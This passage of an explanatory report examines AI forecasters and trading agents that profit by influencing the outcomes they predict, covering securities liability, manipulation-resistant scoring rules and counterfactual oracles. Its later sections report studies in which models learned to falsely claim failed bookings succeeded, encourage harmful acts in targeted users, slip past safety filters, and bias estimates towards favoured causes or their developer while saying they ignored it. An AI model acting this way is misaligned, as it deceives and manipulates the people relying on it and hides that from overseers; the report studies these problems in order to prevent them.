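The project settled in August by handing over its remaining funds, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). Walters called the claim "ridiculous" and said the project couldn't afford to fight it. We therefore can't learn much from the settlement about who made the fund's decisions.

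The complaint in *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026) makes more serious allegations about Zerebro, another of the 11 projects. It alleges that the founders, Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes, promoted an autonomous agent that never worked while secretly using a network of wallets to create trading volume and sell their own tokens. No court has yet accepted these allegations. In the wallet study, Zerebro's holders had a combined net gain of $8.4 million, but that total would include any insiders' gains, and about two thirds of the wallets had lost money.

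In both complaints, the plaintiffs allege that people deceived others and hid behind the software, not that the software came up with a fraud. Shareholders have made similar claims about ordinary companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* describes a suit that accuses Oddity Tech, a beauty company, of overstating its AI, which a short seller's report had described as a basic questionnaire.

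### Fraud without a person who planned it

If people secretly control a supposedly autonomous agent, a court can examine their intentions in the usual way. Intent is harder to establish for an agent like Byrd's. The trading component could profit from moving the price, but it did not receive the text of the posts. The language model wrote the text and invented some of it, including a sale of 10,000 Apple shares, but it had no access to the portfolio. A company that deployed this system could truthfully say that no employee had decided to deceive anyone.

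Fraud under Rule 10b-5 requires intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness. Software is not a legal person, so a court has to find that state of mind in the people or company behind it.

Some offences cannot be defined without intent. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts, to create a false impression of supply or demand. A trader who places the same orders and then changes their mind has done nothing wrong. Byrd showed in 2022 that a learning agent can discover spoofing as its most profitable strategy without anyone telling it to place orders that it will cancel.

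To determine intent, a court could look to the programmer. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a crypto exchange led one firm's program to make trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the firm sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether the firm knew that the traders on the other side were making a mistake. Because the program followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the programmer had known and expected, and it ruled for the firm.

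That approach works less well for a program that learns. Byrd could specify a reward without knowing which strategy would earn it, so we can infer little about the program's later posts from his state of mind when he wrote it. In addition, *Quoine* was a contract case, and its reasoning wouldn't bind an American court in a fraud case.

It might still help with agents that nobody can control after launch. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an agent whose developers sealed its email and Twitter accounts inside protected hardware. Even the developers couldn't get the passwords, and outsiders could check which code was running. This solves the problem Ayrey faced after the typing error, which was proving who writes the posts. But it also means nobody can refuse to publish them, so a court might be able to examine only the decision to seal the agent. If the developers knew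 when they sealed it that it was likely to mislead people, losing control of it later shouldn't excuse them.

### What the operator knew

An operator may also learn about an agent's strategy after launch. Courts commonly define extreme recklessness as a severe departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors, where the defendant knew of the danger or could hardly have missed it. An operator who sees that an agent's posts turn positive whenever it buys, and lets it continue, is in nearly the same position as one who ordered the strategy. A prosecutor would still have to show that the posts were misleading, perhaps because the agent presented them as an independent analyst's opinion.

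This approach has the advantage of punishing people only for what they knew or chose to ignore. It also fits existing law, so it requires no theory about whether a machine can intend anything. As researchers publish more experiments like Byrd's, operators will find it harder to claim they could not have foreseen the problem.

If liability depends on what an operator knew, one who never compares an agent's posts with its trades may be safer than one who does. A firm that makes the comparison creates evidence against itself if it finds a pattern and responds slowly. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they usually need some sign that the defendant suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. They might not find that sign in a small operator who asked for profits and never thought about the posts.

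Agents that reason in words could leave better evidence. Byrd's trading network produced only numbers, but an agent built entirely on a language model might write that it will praise a share before selling it. Such a note would help to prove what the operator knew if the operator had read it, but would be weaker evidence if it sat unread among thousands of pages of logs. An agent's written reasoning also may not match what determined its choice.

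### Liability without intent

Some US rules already apply without proof of intent. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC can enforce two parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act without proving intent to deceive. One of them prohibits obtaining money through misleading statements, so an operator who negligently let an agent praise a share and then sell it could be liable.

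However, Section 17(a) applies only to offers and sales. It is therefore easier to apply to a publisher who promotes a share and then sells it than to a short seller who sells first, publishes a misleading report and then buys the shares back. If an agent gives individual users advice for pay, the SEC may also be able to use the Investment Advisers Act, as it did against the newsletter in the Capital Gains case.

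Securities law may not cover memecoins like GOAT. In February 2025, staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance said that typical memecoins are not securities, though other laws against fraud could still apply. This helps explain why buyers of agent tokens have turned to consumer law. The ai16z suit alleged false advertising, deceptive practices, negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment. None of these claims requires proof that the defendant intended to deceive. The plaintiffs in the Zerebro case made the same four claims and added fraud and breach of contract.

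A stricter approach would hold the operator liable for the effect, regardless of what anyone knew. The European rule on scalping comes close to this because its text doesn't mention intent. A court would still have to treat the agent's posts and trades as the operator's own, but that seems a small step if the operator owns the account and keeps the money.

The argument for liability by effect is that the operator chose to connect a publishing system to a trading system, and profits when the combination works. The operator is also better placed than readers to prevent the harm. If it can keep the profits from accidental manipulation, it has little reason to look for an agent that doesn't manipulate.

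The main objection is that accurate analysis moves prices too. An agent that finds a real accounting fraud, shorts the company and publishes the evidence would have the same effect on the price as one that invents the fraud, so a rule based purely on effect would punish both. The European rule avoids this by exempting publishers who disclose their conflict of interest, but an operator could then attach a standard disclosure to every post and leave the agent free to steer prices.

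A regulator might also be unable to prove how much of an agent's profit came from its posts, even if it could prove that the agent traded around them. Byrd could rerun the same five days without the posts, and the size of their effect is still uncertain after 360 trials. A regulator would have only one history to examine, in which news, other traders and chance also moved the price.

It would also be unfair to punish people, especially with prison, for effects they could not have foreseen. The case for liability based on effects is stronger when the penalty is having to return the profit, because an operator has a weak claim to money made by misleading people, even accidentally.

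### Duties to test and supervise

Regulators can also require operators to take precautions. In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have risk controls and supervise their use. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012 when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate safeguards and did not have to show that anyone had meant to disrupt the market.

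The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading come closer to addressing steering. They require investment firms to test and monitor their trading systems, and to have controls that prevent anyone from using those systems for market abuse. A firm that fails to do this breaches the rules even if it has not manipulated a market.

Both sets of rules concentrate on orders. An agent like Byrd's could place only genuine orders within its limits, and publish only posts that pass a separate check for offensive or obviously false content. To catch steering, a firm would have to examine orders and posts together. For example, it could check whether the tone of the posts predicts the agent's next trades, or switch off the posts in a simulation and see whether profits fall. Byrd's results suggest the profit test would need a great many trials.

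Supervision would do little about someone outside any regulated firm who runs an anonymous agent. It can also fail if an agent keeps learning after its last test. But it gives careful firms a reason to look for problems, whereas a standard based only on knowledge may discourage them from looking.

The standards lead to different results for four hypothetical operators. Suppose that in each case an agent misleads readers about a share, discloses nothing and profits from the price movement:

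| What the operator did | Fraud based on intent or recklessness | Negligence or failure to supervise | Liability by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to talk up its holdings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asked only for profit, saw the pattern and carried on | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Asked only for profit and never checked | Only if the danger was obvious | Probably | Yes |
| Tested the agent carefully and stopped it when the pattern appeared | No | No | Yes |

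A rule would be hard to defend if it let the third operator keep the money but exposed the second to prosecution for having checked. A duty to test would remove most of that difference, because the third operator would have breached it by not checking.

The fourth operator did what regulators would want, and fining it would give other firms less reason to be as careful. But the agent's readers lost money, and the operator still has it. It seems fairest to make the operator return the profit without further penalty, although someone would first have to work out how much of it came from the posts.

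## Scoring rules that remove the reward for influence

Under an ordinary proper scoring rule, a forecaster who can influence events scores better by making them easier to predict. A client can try to remove this reward by changing the scoring rule, asking a different question or hiring a second forecaster.

### Rules tuned for influence

For a yes-or-no event, the misstatement in the best forecast is the forecaster's influence times g/g′, where g and g′ are the slope and curvature of G, the expected score of an honest forecast. To make g/g′ small, Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule. In its simplest form, the payment is:

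e^(Kq) × (1/K + y − q)

Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and K is a large number. Under this rule g/g′ is 1/K at every forecast, so if the influence is at most L, the misstatement is at most L/K.

In the crowdfunding example, the influence is 0.3. With K set at 30, the best forecast is 58.6 per cent, which makes the true probability 57.6 per cent. The gap is one percentage point, compared with 3.75 points under the Brier score.

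The drawback is that the penalty for an error depends heavily on the true probability. With K at 30, the penalty for exaggerating by one percentage point is 148 times as large when the truth is two thirds as when it is one half, and 26 billion times as large at 90 per cent as at 10. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this defect, even for probabilities between 25 and 75 per cent. The disparity grows exponentially as the client demands smaller errors. An AI model trained on such a rule might estimate probabilities near two thirds well but those near one half poorly.

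A tuned rule still rewards some honest forecasts more than others. In the bank-run example, the forecast that scores best under the exponential rule gives a run a probability of about 94 per cent, and the probability of a run is then about 92 per cent. If the client had asked for the probability that the bank survives, the same rule would have favoured a forecast that it probably survives, so the wording of the question could determine what happens to the bank.

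To see why the guarantee fails with three or more outcomes, we can draw a three-outcome forecast as a point in a triangle, and G as a bowl-shaped surface above it. To keep every misstatement small, the surface has to curve sharply in every direction relative to its steepness. An exponential surface can do this in the uphill direction. But if it also curved that sharply sideways, every contour line away from the triangle's edges would be a tiny loop around the bottom of a bowl. These loops couldn't cover the triangle, because they would all have to surround the same lowest point.

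Splitting the question into three yes-or-no questions doesn't help, because the three scores add up to another proper scoring rule for the whole forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when the influence is small, the smallest error a client can guarantee shrinks no faster than the influence.

### Asking what would happen under each response

A client can instead ask for conditional forecasts of what would happen if people responded in a particular way. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster would give one probability of an outbreak with social distancing and another without it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly forecasts temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

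Boeken and colleagues show that conditioning a forecast on the response removes the forecast's influence if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and nothing hidden affects both the response and the outcome. Once the response is fixed, the forecast then makes no further difference, and exactly one conditional forecast is correct. They also prove that if the forecast can affect the outcome by any other path, some pattern of reactions along that path leaves no correct forecast.

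Suppose that a frightening forecast keeps people at home even without a government order. Let q be the published probability of an outbreak without an order, and let the true probability be 0.9 − 0.4q. The honest forecast is then 64 per cent, but a forecast of 61 per cent gets a better expected Brier score. It makes people slightly less careful, which raises the probability of an outbreak to 66 per cent and makes the outcome easier to predict. The score again rewards the forecaster for influencing the outcome, through a response that the client forgot to ask about.

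A hidden common cause creates a different problem. A government might order distancing because of the forecast or because of hospital reports that the forecaster hasn't seen. If it orders distancing after a reassuring forecast, the hospitals are probably filling up. So the forecast affects what we can infer about the outbreak from an order.

A forecast can also influence the outcome when the client describes a response too broadly. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without specifying the dish. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap, which changes how much they enjoy it.

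Conditional forecasts work best when someone makes a distinct decision before the outcome. They are much less useful for a bank run, because the depositors' response is the run. Share prices have a similar problem, since people respond to a forecast by buying and selling, which sets the price.

Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to justify assuming that no influence leaks. They mention a simpler approach from a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland, which looked only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could make much difference. Some safety researchers have proposed a more drastic version, an oracle that forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

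### The lie that nobody tests

Conditional forecasts create a new problem when the client uses them to choose what to do. Suppose a company has two plans, A with a 60 per cent chance of success and B with a 5 per cent chance. The company asks one forecaster for both probabilities, adopts the plan with the higher forecast, and applies the Brier penalty to that forecast.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Plan adopted | Expected penalty |
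|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | A | 0.24 |
| 4% | 5% | B | 0.0475 |

The forecaster can reduce its expected penalty by four fifths by giving plan A a 4 per cent chance of success. The company then adopts plan B, which almost certainly fails, as forecast. Since the company never tries plan A, it doesn't find out that the forecast for plan A was false.

The published version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses the example of a hospital that gives extra intensive care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, extra care would cut the risk from 90 to 20 per cent. A forecaster that maximises its accuracy score puts the risk at exactly 70 per cent, so these patients don't get the extra care and 90 per cent of them die.

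Conditional forecasts alone don't remove the reward for influence. The forecaster scores best by truthfully reporting a 90 per cent risk without extra care and falsely claiming that extra care would raise it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.09 instead of the 0.16 it would get for honest forecasts.

A forecaster may also lie to be paid for what it knows. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that uses a market to choose between solar and wind power. The market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the option the company chooses. The current forecasts are a 67 per cent chance of profit for solar and 40 per cent for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 33 per cent.

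If the trader is honest, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and pays the trader for the correction. The company makes the worse investment because the trader had better information about solar.

Othman and Sandholm identified the underlying problem in 2010 by studying a single forecaster and a client who always takes the action that looks best. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can ensure that the client takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth.

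### Paying for good outcomes

One solution is to give up symmetry and pay more for good outcomes. Othman and Sandholm showed that this works when the only outcomes are "good" and "bad". For example, the company could pay 2p − p² if the adopted plan succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the forecast for that plan. An honest forecast then earns p² on average, which is 0.36 for plan A and 0.0025 for plan B. The forecaster has no reason to hide plan A. It also has no reason to oversell plan B, because a forecast of 61 per cent for B would lose 0.31 on average.

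Boeken and colleagues extend the idea to clients with more complicated goals. The client pays the forecaster according to how much the client values the result, plus a bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so that the forecaster never gains by steering the client to a worse one. If a success is worth 1 to the company, the two plans differ in value by 0.55, so a bonus of up to 0.5 is safe. If the plans were almost equally good, the bonus would have to be tiny.

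Chen and colleagues point out that a client may not need forecasts. It could instead ask an expert to recommend an action and offer the expert a percentage of the profit.

All these rules give the forecaster a stake in the outcome that is meant to match the client's interests. Hudson objects that the client has to specify the value of every outcome, and that the method can fail if an outcome changes the client's preferences or its ability to report them. For instance, a forecaster rewarded for the client's satisfaction would gain by making the client easier to satisfy.

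### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues also study a method that keeps the accuracy score and doesn't require the client to say which outcomes it prefers. The client chooses an action at random, giving every action some chance of being chosen, and divides the score by the probability it gave the chosen action.

Suppose the company adopts the plan that looks better with a probability of 90 per cent and the other with a probability of 10 per cent. If it adopts the unlikely plan, it multiplies the forecaster's penalty by ten. On average, this exactly makes up for how rarely the company tests that plan. The forecaster's expected penalty is therefore the sum of the penalties for both plans, whichever one its forecasts favour:

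- for honest forecasts: 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875
- for calling plan A a 4 per cent prospect: 0.5536 + 0.0475 = 0.6011

Chen and colleagues compare the client to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and giving more weight to the unlikely ones.

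The client must have some chance of taking every action, because a score can't depend on outcomes the client never observes. If two forecasters disagree only about an action the client will certainly not take, any given report earns both of them the same amount on average, so no payment can make each of them strictly prefer to report what they believe.

Under this method, the company sometimes adopts the plan that it knows is worse, which lowers its chance of success in the example from 60 to 54.5 per cent. It could try the worse plan only once in 10,000 times, but it would then have to multiply the penalty by 10,000 when it did. Hudson notes that training an AI system this way would take huge amounts of data, because the informative cases would hardly ever occur. The client also has to know the exact probability with which it chooses each plan, and people often don't.

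A worse problem is that the forecaster must believe the client would carry out a terrible option if it were chosen at random. No decent hospital would withhold life-saving care from one patient in a hundred to test a forecast. If the forecaster expects the hospital to back out, it no longer has a reason to be honest. Random choice is more realistic for a client that makes thousands of low-stakes decisions, such as a website choosing headlines.

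### Scoring the misstatement alone

For a forecast q and a true probability p, only the uncertainty part of the expected Brier penalty, p(1 − p), gives a forecaster a reason to make events more predictable. Boeken and colleagues show how a client can remove it if several comparable outcomes follow the same forecast. If there are n of them and a fraction r are successes, the client charges:

(r − q)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

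The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in the number of successes. If the forecast was 60 per cent and five out of ten campaigns succeeded, the penalty is 0.01 − 0.028, or about −0.018. The penalty for a single batch can be negative, but its expected value is exactly (q − p)².

Under this rule, the forecaster gains nothing by steering the company from plan A to plan B, because an honest forecast has an expected charge of zero for either plan. But the rule also doesn't penalise it for lying about the plan that the company rejects. In the bank-run example, honest forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all have the same expected score, so the rule would no longer favour the extremes.

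The client needs at least two comparable outcomes for each action, so the rule cannot be used for a one-off event such as the possible failure of a particular bank. The outcomes must also be closely comparable. If the client groups days that have a 10 per cent chance of rain with days that have a 90 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 50 per cent every day will do as well as one who can tell the days apart.

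### A contest between forecasters

Hudson's proposal lets the client use a symmetric accuracy score and still take the best-looking action every time. It requires at least two forecasters. Each is paid its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others:

payment to forecaster i = s(i) − average of s(j) over all the other forecasters j

Here s is a symmetric, strictly proper score for the forecast about the action the client takes. The payments always sum to zero. In the simplest version, the client judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it.

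The main theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If everyone is honest, no forecaster can gain by changing its own forecasts. Other equilibria may exist, but in all of them the client takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and every forecaster is honest about that action.

The contest works because moving the client to a more predictable action improves every honest forecaster's accuracy equally, and the differences between them stay the same. The table applies it to the company's two plans, using the Brier score:

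| First forecaster (A, B) | Second forecaster (A, B) | Plan adopted | First forecaster's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 5% | 60%, 5% | A | 0 |
| 4%, 5% | 60%, 5% | A | −0.31 |
| 60%, 90% | 60%, 5% | B | −0.72 |
| 4%, 5% | 4%, 5% | B | 0 |

The lie that scored so well for a single forecaster now loses 0.31, because the honest rival's forecast keeps plan A under consideration and the company tests it. In the last row, both forecasters tell the lie and the company adopts the bad plan. This isn't an equilibrium, because either forecaster could gain 0.31 by telling the truth about plan A.

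If a client has two forecasters and does not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts, it can average their forecasts, provided that it ranks actions by something like expected value. With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail because a single honest forecaster may not be able to outweigh the others.

Hudson also proves that zero-sum rules are the only symmetric rules that can achieve this. The published version slightly widens the class by allowing an extra payment that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson concludes that the right incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident. The proof does not rule out paying more for success, because such a rule isn't symmetric, or choosing actions at random, because the client then sometimes takes a worse action.

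The contest removes the reason to lie about rejected actions but gives little reason to be accurate about them. A client that wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose among them at random. The client can exclude any action it would never willingly take, which Chen and colleagues' method does not allow, so a hospital would not have to withhold life-saving care.

The client can also search a long list of actions by repeatedly asking which half contains the best choice. A list of 1,000 actions takes about ten rounds. The professor, for example, could choose a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish. This makes it practical to describe actions in enough detail to leave the forecast little room for influence.

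### A test in a toy environment

Hudson tested the contest in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated client with random preferences chose among the actions and was more likely to choose those that looked better. Hudson trained a forecasting model and deliberately rewarded it for influencing the client's choice.

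Without the contest, the model became very accurate about the actions the client took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, at which point the client's results stopped improving. With the contest, accuracy increased on both measures and the client's results kept improving.

Hudson ran the contest either between identical copies of the model or between two variants made by randomly switching off parts of it. Both versions prevented steering about equally well. In a second experiment, the model had already learned to steer. The contest between variants reduced the steering faster and further than simply removing the reward for influence, while the contest between identical copies did about as well as removing it. We would expect this last result because identical copies always tie, so neither can improve its score by changing the client's choice.

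The results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two forecasts or had the client average the forecasts. But the client in the main experiments chose at random, and every action had some chance of being chosen, which gave it some of the protection that Chen and colleagues' method provides. In one check, Hudson limited the choice to the better half of the actions and found no major change. That check did not directly test a client who always takes the best-looking action, and none of the experiments used real-world data.

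### When the contest fails

The theorem assumes that the forecasters know the same things. Suppose the second forecaster knows that plan A has a 60 per cent chance but knows nothing about plan B, so it says 50 per cent. The company averages the forecasts. If the first forecaster is honest, the company adopts plan A and both forecasters score zero.

The first forecaster can do better by forecasting 0 per cent for plan A and 11 per cent for plan B. The averages are then 30 per cent for A and 30.5 per cent for B, so the company adopts plan B. The second forecaster's error is 45 points and the first's is 6, which earns the first an expected payment of 0.20. This particular strategy would fail if the company used the most favourable forecast for each plan, but Hudson's theorem doesn't cover forecasters with different information, whichever rule the company uses.

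Using two copies of one AI model makes it more likely that both have the same information. However, each copy might reason that the other will report whatever it reports. It would then expect a score of zero whatever it said, so the contest would give it no reason to be honest.

The contest also works only if the conditional forecasts have removed all other influence. Suppose two newspapers compete with unconditional forecasts of the bank run, and depositors react to the average. If one says 90 per cent, the other can say zero. The average is then 45 per cent, which makes the true probability of a run about 41 per cent. Both papers are badly wrong, but the one that said zero is closer, so it wins. A forecaster that could also act on the world in other ways, perhaps by secretly helping or sabotaging a plan, would have even more ways to make its rival wrong.

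The forecasters' payments always sum to zero, so collusion can't change the total. In the last row of the table, both forecasters lied and neither lost anything. If one unit of score is worth $1,000, either of them could earn about $314 by breaking the agreement and telling the truth. They would both have reason to keep lying if each had an outside stake that paid more than $314 when the company adopted plan B.

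Two systems from one developer are likely to share such a stake, since the same firm may profit from the outcomes they cause. A client could reduce that risk by hiring forecasters from competing developers. But those forecasters would probably know different things, which makes the theorem's other main assumption less likely to hold.

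## Whether training teaches a system to steer, and how to prevent it

A scoring rule determines which forecast scores best, but a system will only give that forecast if its training teaches it to. Under the same scoring rule, some training methods teach a system to raise its score by influencing outcomes, while others do not.

### Which training methods find the reward

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents two very simple tests of whether training teaches a system to steer. In each, a learner can improve its results either in the way the designer intended or by changing the situations it will face later. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner acts as if it didn't exist.

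In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. By accepting an extra squared error of about 0.25 now, the learner makes the next round easier to predict.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

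| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but an agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers set the agent to count only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is the undesired result here because it means the agent has found the reward for changing its own future, which it was supposed to ignore.

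Ordinary gradient descent passed the first test, and REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, passed the second. Many learners failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to improve their own circumstances scored well and so were copied. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more common.

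Without selection between learners, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in three of five runs. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperating appears more rewarding than it is.

These learners were tiny, and one had a single adjustable number. The tests still support the earlier worry about developers who train several forecasters and keep the one with the best live record.

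Krueger and colleagues propose a fix called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's influence goes to the next learner to arrive. A learner then gains no advantage over its rivals by making the world easier to predict, as in a zero-sum contest between forecasters. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time in one setting with ten learners.

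The fix didn't work well in a more realistic simulation of a news service, where seeing an article made users more interested in its topic and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, so the more accurate recommenders were the ones that exploited their influence on users. The researchers built this influence into the simulation, so the result doesn't measure how much real readers change.

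### Language models trained for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training.

In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users rated the model poorly when it admitted the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

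When only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their personalities. It gave harmful encouragement to those users and appropriate advice to everyone else. After this training, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A developer who relied on such tests, or on average user experience, would probably have missed the problem.

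Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, a form of steering that the filter didn't recognise. For example, it asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

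The researchers got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They didn't test real users, and they concede that one of their four settings, in which users who take harmful advice then enjoy the results, is unrealistic. But the 2 per cent result means the method could be dangerous even if nearly all real users give sensible feedback.

Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent. The size of that last increase may partly reflect a low starting rate. The models did this even when explicitly instructed to be truthful.

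### Forecasts from current models

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far nine current models bend forecasts towards a user's hopes or beliefs. Each model answered eight questions, such as how likely a crewed landing on Mars is by 2040, with and without a sentence about the user. The score is the average shift towards the user, as a percentage of the largest shift possible. If a model's usual forecast is 40 per cent, a score of 10 corresponds to telling a believer 46 per cent or a sceptic 36 per cent.

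Scores ranged from 9 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to 35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a follow-up with four of the models, telling them not to cheat or be sneaky changed their scores by at most four points.

Part of this shift may be reasonable. Some of the imaginary users said they worked in the relevant field, and an expert's opinion is evidence. Phan and colleagues chose seven of the questions because models' answers to them had shifted in earlier tests, so the scores don't show how common the problem is.

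Flattery doesn't fully explain the results either. Claude Fable 5.1 and two other models moved much further towards sceptics than towards believers. On the eighth question, about whether an "AI bubble" would burst, models gave lower estimates to users about to invest in an AI company, as those users would hope. But in earlier tests, they had also given lower estimates to users betting on a crash.

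In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence of steering. They asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Other prompts swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would favor the good cause about half the time.

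The most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave estimates that helped the good cause about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 58 per cent for GPT-5.6. In one example, an answer below 40 million spots would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, even though it wrote that it was ignoring the bet.

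This comes close to directly testing whether a publisher would have given a different answer if the reaction had been worth nothing to it. Nobody had rewarded these models according to where the money went. Betley and colleagues attribute the bias to values the models already had, so removing the reward for influence from a forecasting score might not prevent steering, because a model could have acquired a reason to steer from another part of its training.

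Those values can favour the model's developer. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. A similar bias appeared when the user asked whether any company would reach artificial general intelligence and the prompt mentioned a particular company only by tagging it in a tweet. A model might have treated the investment question as one about the particular company's prospects, but that doesn't explain the bias in the second case.

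Many of the biases were small, and the prompts were artificial. But the biases are hard to train away, because developers can't tell from a single answer whether the model would have answered another user differently. They have to compare many answers to matched prompts, and they need to know which detail to vary.

### Scoring an answer only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to stop a forecaster's influence from affecting its score. They call the design a counterfactual oracle. An episode might go like this:

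1. A client asks what a company's profit will be next year, and the oracle writes an answer that nobody can see yet.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer for good. Suppose it does so once in every 100 episodes.
3. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then does the client read the answer.
4. If the device does hide the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the company's results and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

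Let E be the event that the answer stays hidden, o the answer, F the actual profit and S the scoring rule. The oracle's expected reward is:

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

In 99 episodes out of 100, the oracle gets no reward, whatever it says, so it can't gain by persuading or frightening the reader. In the remaining episode there is no reader, so the answer can't affect the profit, and the usual argument for honesty applies. The oracle doesn't know which kind of episode it is in, so its best answer is always the profit it would expect if nobody read the answer.

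That answer may be wrong once people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For a company that would earn 6 if the prediction stayed hidden, the trained network predicted 6. Publishing that prediction changed the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The correct public forecast would have been 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden predictions.

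Whether this matters depends on what the client wants to know. If the oracle says that an outbreak would be 90 per cent likely if nobody saw a forecast, a government can order social distancing to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the same point about asking for future risks, where the client wants predictions that people will prevent from coming true. But a hospital that needs to know how many beds to prepare after the warning would get the wrong number, because the forecast leaves out the warning's effect.

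The answer can also become useless if people come to depend on the oracle. A central bank that consulted it every morning would behave oddly on a morning when the answer was missing, and the oracle would be forecasting that day instead of a normal one. If the bank asked a second oracle instead, the first would have to predict what happens after people read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking the same question again after an answer has been hidden.

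The design assumes that the oracle can't corrupt the automated scoring and optimizes only its reward for the current episode. It also needs questions whose answers can later be scored automatically. To score an answer about whether a treatment works, for example, somebody has to try the treatment even though the answer stays hidden. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in 100 were hidden, a million questions would yield 10,000 training examples.

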